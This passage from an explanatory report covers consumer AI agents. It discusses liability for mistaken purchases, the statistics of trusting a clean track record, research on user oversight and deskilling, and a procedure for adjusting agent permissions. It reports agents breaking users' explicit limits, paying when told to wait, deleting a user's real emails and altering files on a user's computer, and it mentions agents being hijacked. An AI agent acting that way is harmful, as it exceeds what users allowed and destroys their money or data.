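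In the UK and EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. This helps when an agent is hijacked, but much less when the agent put the wrong item in the basket and the customer approved the payment.

Regulators have so far concentrated on businesses that use agents. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) issued guidance telling businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even when another company supplied the agent. According to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law*, a business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

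The law on agents that work for consumers is less developed. On 30 October 2026, four UK regulators, including those for finance and data protection, published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, according to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* page. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 should help, because it requires a company to provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill and doesn't let it escape that duty in its terms. A user would still have to show that the provider had been careless, and one wrong purchase may not prove that.

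Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers the destruction of private data but not purely financial losses. A family might therefore have a claim if a defective agent erased their photographs, but a traveller would not have one for a wrong booking.

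In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open". In October, Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) still described the protections for Americans as "murky".

### A wrong $400 purchase

Suppose a user in Ohio asks an agent to buy the 120-volt version of a particular espresso machine for at most $420. The agent buys the 230-volt version for $400 with the user's saved credit card. The shop's page clearly listed the voltage.

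**The user** bears the loss at first, because the shop received a valid order and had no reason to doubt it. If the shop accepts returns within 30 days for a 10% fee, and posting the machine back costs $30, the user loses $70. If the sale was final, the user has to resell the machine or lose the full $400. A British shopper with the same problem could normally use the 14-day right and lose only the return postage.

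The provider is the fairest one to ask for the money, because its agent broke an explicit limit. But its terms may limit what it owes. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US users did not guarantee accuracy and capped the company's liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was higher. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, and only after establishing that the company was liable. Few people would sue over $70, so a polite complaint with the request and the log attached is a more realistic first step.

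**The seller** owes nothing beyond its returns policy, since it supplied what the order specified. If its page had wrongly described the machine as 120-volt, it would owe a full refund. It would also struggle to defend itself if its own chatbot had given the wrong voltage, as Air Canada did after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares.

**The card issuer** would probably treat the payment as authorised. The issuer can still help if the shop misdescribed the machine, never delivered it or charged twice for one order. Two separate orders are harder to dispute because the shop may have fulfilled both.

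An issuer can choose to cover more than the law requires. Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* presented this as a future benefit for eligible customers who have authorised a registered agent, provided the agent has sent American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. If the espresso machine purchase met these conditions, the record would show "120-volt" and the user should get the $400 back.

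Without such a record, the issuer can't tell whether the agent disobeyed its instructions or the customer changed their mind. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a banking conference in November, likewise says that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed payment mandate could show what was authorised, provided it includes the detail in dispute. If the mandate covered only the price and the shop, this purchase would look correct.

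Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, makes the moral argument that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." This is persuasive when the agent breaks a stated limit, but less so when the user asked for "a good espresso machine" and left the judging to the agent, as people do whenever they delegate.

There is a good practical argument for making providers pay when their agents break stated limits. If that happened in one purchase out of 200, with an average loss of $70 after returns, covering every loss would cost the provider 35 cents per purchase. The provider could add that to its price and would have a reason to reduce the errors, which users can't do themselves. Providers might respond with more approval prompts, and some users would dispute purchases they merely regretted. A saved copy of the request would resolve many of those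 disputes, so users should keep one outside the agent's chat history.

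## Changing the amount of trust over time

After an agent has booked 50 train tickets without a mistake, its user will probably want to check it less. That makes sense because checking takes time, but a clean record is weaker evidence about the next task than it seems.

### How much a clean record justifies

After an agent completes 50 tasks without a failure, the user can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 6%. If an agent fails at a share p of its tasks, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 6% of the time therefore still has about a 5% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure (0.94⁵⁰). When n is more than about 30, the upper limit on the failure rate after n successes in a row is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, the limit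 falls to 1%.

The true failure rate is probably well below the upper limit. If the user starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a reasonable estimate is (failures + 1) / (tasks + 2), which is about 2% after 50 clean tasks. The upper limit is safer to use when a mistake would be hard to bear.

The number of clean tasks a user needs depends on how accurate the agent has to be. The table uses the thresholds worked out earlier for archiving emails and cancelling hotel rooms.

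| Task | Success rate needed | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a $300 room that the hotel would restore for $5 | 33% | 3 |
| Archiving emails | 71% | 9 |
| Cancelling a $300 room for good | 97% | 92 |

A traveller who cancels three bookings a year would need about 30 years to collect 92 error-free cancellations. For rare and expensive tasks, making mistakes reversible is much quicker than waiting for a long enough track record.

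### What makes a record misleading

The rule of three assumes that the next task resembles the previous ones and that the same agent will do it. Someone who delegates two bookings a week needs almost three years to reach 300, by which time the provider will probably have replaced the model several times. Each replacement may be better on average but worse at something the user relies on.

Tasks change too. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a toy inbox, then started deleting messages from her much larger real one. The change can be too gradual to notice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The average task became about 27% more valuable, measured by what a freelancer would charge for it, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell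 from 33% to 19%. New users account for some of that shift, but anyone whose own work changed in this way would by April have been basing their trust on the tool's record with easier or less valuable tasks.

A record also includes only the failures that the user noticed. If the user notices half of them, 50 tasks with no noticed failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The most serious failures may be the ones missing, since the experienced users in the study by Mittal and colleagues rated severe failures as the hardest to notice.

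People barely learn how reliable an AI is unless someone tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an adviser. The researchers told the AI adviser which answer to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable AI 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

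These participants took advice rather than delegating purchases, but a user who never opens the hotel's booking page lacks the same feedback. Fifty unchecked bookings therefore don't show that the tool succeeded 50 times.

### How people loosen control

The best data on how users change their level of control as they gain experience come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when by default it still asked users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

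Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Most turns were short, with a median of 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

Anthropic interprets the change as experienced users no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something needs correcting. Data from its own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, it made sense to supervise it less.

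The same figures are consistent with growing complacency. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions should rise when people switch approvals off, even if they pay no more attention. Turns may also get longer with experience. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of turns means fewer interruptions per action than the beginner's 5%. In Anthropic's later report, a prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and one from a novice about five, although that report rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with the tool.

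Catching a mistake is only one reason users interrupt an agent. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had what they needed.

Some of the change may have nothing to do with trust or attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may have changed a default they disliked, or taken on harder tasks that need more input. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. People can also rely on a tool more without trusting it more. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot users in three countries, found that their doubts about accuracy often mattered less than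 their sense of being able to do more.

To distinguish better-placed attention from complacency, researchers would need to measure what share of the agent's serious mistakes the same people catch as they gain experience. With users' consent, a provider could plant harmless test errors at random and compare each person's first 50 sessions with later ones. Users who have learned where to look should catch at least as many serious errors as before while approving more of the harmless steps unread, whereas complacent users should catch fewer serious errors. So far, the evidence for complacency is more direct. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands found such a decline within a single session, though it did not follow people for months.

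There seem to be no comparable figures for consumer web agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features and safeguards of agents on the market, found that Perplexity's Comet worked without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent used for sensitive actions. The index also found no published safety evaluations specific to Comet's agent.

The closest field data come from *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), which covers two tools for researchers. Users of the report-writing tool clicked on the cited evidence 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. Users of the paper-finding tool clicked through to the papers 24% less often over the same period, apparently because the list of results told them enough. Experience can lead to more checking or less, depending on the tool.

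Programmers' habits may also be a poor guide for shoppers, because a shopper who stops checking a booking agent is taking a bigger risk. A programmer can run code to see whether it works. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, nearly half of them for software work, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

### How far trust falls after a mistake

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make even a small mistake, though they would forgive a human adviser for the same mistake. In other studies, people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Most of this work used simple tools that gave a number or a choice between two options.

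Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the auction's rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought that chance was worth. If they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, that was 50 cents multiplied by its success rate.

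| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of using the tool | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| Three | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| Five | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants bid much less than the good tool was worth, but they barely distinguished it from one that failed five times as often. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. The low bids may have been partly justified, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could. People also dislike risking money. But neither reason explains why bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents. Anthis and colleagues also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

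Trust in conversational AI can fall too little after the AI makes mistakes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students learned after each conversation whether the AI had been right. Even after it had been wrong all four times, 61% accepted its answer to a fifth question they had been unsure about. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, the reverse of algorithm aversion.

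In practice, people's reactions to AI errors vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that encountering AI's invented facts had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant loss. Among first-time users of the scientific research tools, only 10% of those who encountered an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt succeeded. Some of those who left may have asked for something the tool could not do, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

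Whether a user has lost too much trust after a mistake depends on the agent's record before it. By the simple estimate above, a user whose first task fails should put the failure rate at 67%, so giving up is understandable. If 49 tasks went well before the failure, the estimate rises only from 2% to about 4%. That is too high to let the agent keep cancelling $300 rooms, where the highest acceptable failure rate is about 3%, but low enough to let it keep archiving emails.

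Counting failures treats them all alike, but some are much more informative than others. Picking a slightly worse hotel is an ordinary mistake. But if an agent pays after the user told it to wait, it has shown that a written limit doesn't stop it, and the user should immediately stop relying on that limit, even if the agent has a long clean record.

People may also keep delegating to an agent they distrust because they trust themselves even less. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a long-standing account in which people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. If this account is right, a user who can no longer do a task will find it harder to take the task back after the agent fails.

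### Skills that people lose or never learn

The evidence on whether older tools weakened people's skills was uneven. Recent research on AI includes a randomised trial, which gives better evidence, but mainly about learning something new.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing it questions. The scores differed most on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. The group without AI had met and fixed more errors on their own.

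Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
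| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have asked the most questions. The trial also tested people right after about half an hour's work, so it can't show what they would remember months later. But it suggests that people can delegate and still learn if they take a few more minutes to understand the result.

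Two studies of other tasks had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after they lost access to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests. In both studies people chose whether to use AI, so those who were struggling may have used it more.

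Evidence on the loss of existing skills comes mainly from doctors who look for growths in the bowel with software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate in examinations they did without the software was 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 unassisted examinations, but it was not randomised, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

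Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 27% and 28%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly before and after the period with the software. The study could have missed a modest loss, and the experienced doctors may have had little to lose, since the software hadn't helped them.

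Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. The drop in Poland may therefore have been temporary. Scientific American reports that the Polish researchers suspected the cause was reduced motivation and focus, which people could presumably recover. That is only partly reassuring for someone who delegates web tasks, because they, like the Polish doctors, keep using the tool and occasionally have to judge a result without its help.

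Learning with AI doesn't always harm skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with detection software later did better on quality measures, though the study had only six doctors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, partly because usage data show what people produce but not what they learn.

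A user who delegates tasks doesn't need to keep every skill. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact command syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, but reading code, understanding the concepts and finding errors still matter for supervision. Someone who delegates a hotel booking can safely forget where the date picker is on the site, but they need to know roughly what a room costs, how to read the cancellation terms, and how to find and change the booking without the agent.

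People with a working knowledge of a task may succeed with an AI tool nearly as often as experts do. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each person's expertise at the task. Novices achieved a clearly verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate to expert. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the link between them may look stronger than it is.

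Users can practise these skills while they check the agent's work. It takes a few seconds to guess the price before opening the shortlist, or to ask the agent why it rejected the cheapest room.

### Widening and narrowing what an agent may do

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem described above.

1. **Set the target first.** Estimate what a mistake would cost and decide how many clean tasks would justify the next permission. A target chosen after a run of successes is likely to be too low.
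2. **Start with small tasks that are easy to undo.** Let the agent list hotels before it books any, or label emails before it archives them. Use real accounts with read-only access where possible.
3. **Count only checked results.** Compare each one with the hotel's or bank's own record, and note any failure, even a harmless one.
4. **Add one permission at a time.** The agent might first fill in a booking form and stop, then pay for refundable rooms with a capped card after asking, and later pay for them without asking. A user who adds two permissions at once may not be able to tell which one caused a new problem.
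5. **Start a new count when the task changes.** Fifty train tickets are little evidence about flights, and a clean record with £60 purchases doesn't justify a £2,000 one.
6. **Review the agent after every update.** Check that the permission settings are still in place, restore the approval prompt for anything costly and check the next ten tasks. If the failure rate has risen to 20%, ten tasks have an 89% chance of revealing it. They would probably miss a rise from 1% to 3%, so costly actions should keep their prompt for longer.
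7. **After a failure, remove the permission that made it possible.** In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, one participant's agent altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She cut its access to read-only, which removed the danger without giving up the agent. If the cause is unclear, go back to read-only access for everything until it is found.
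8. **Restore access in the same small steps.** An apology or a promise from the agent doesn't count towards the target. A new series of checked tasks does, once the user has changed whatever allowed the failure.
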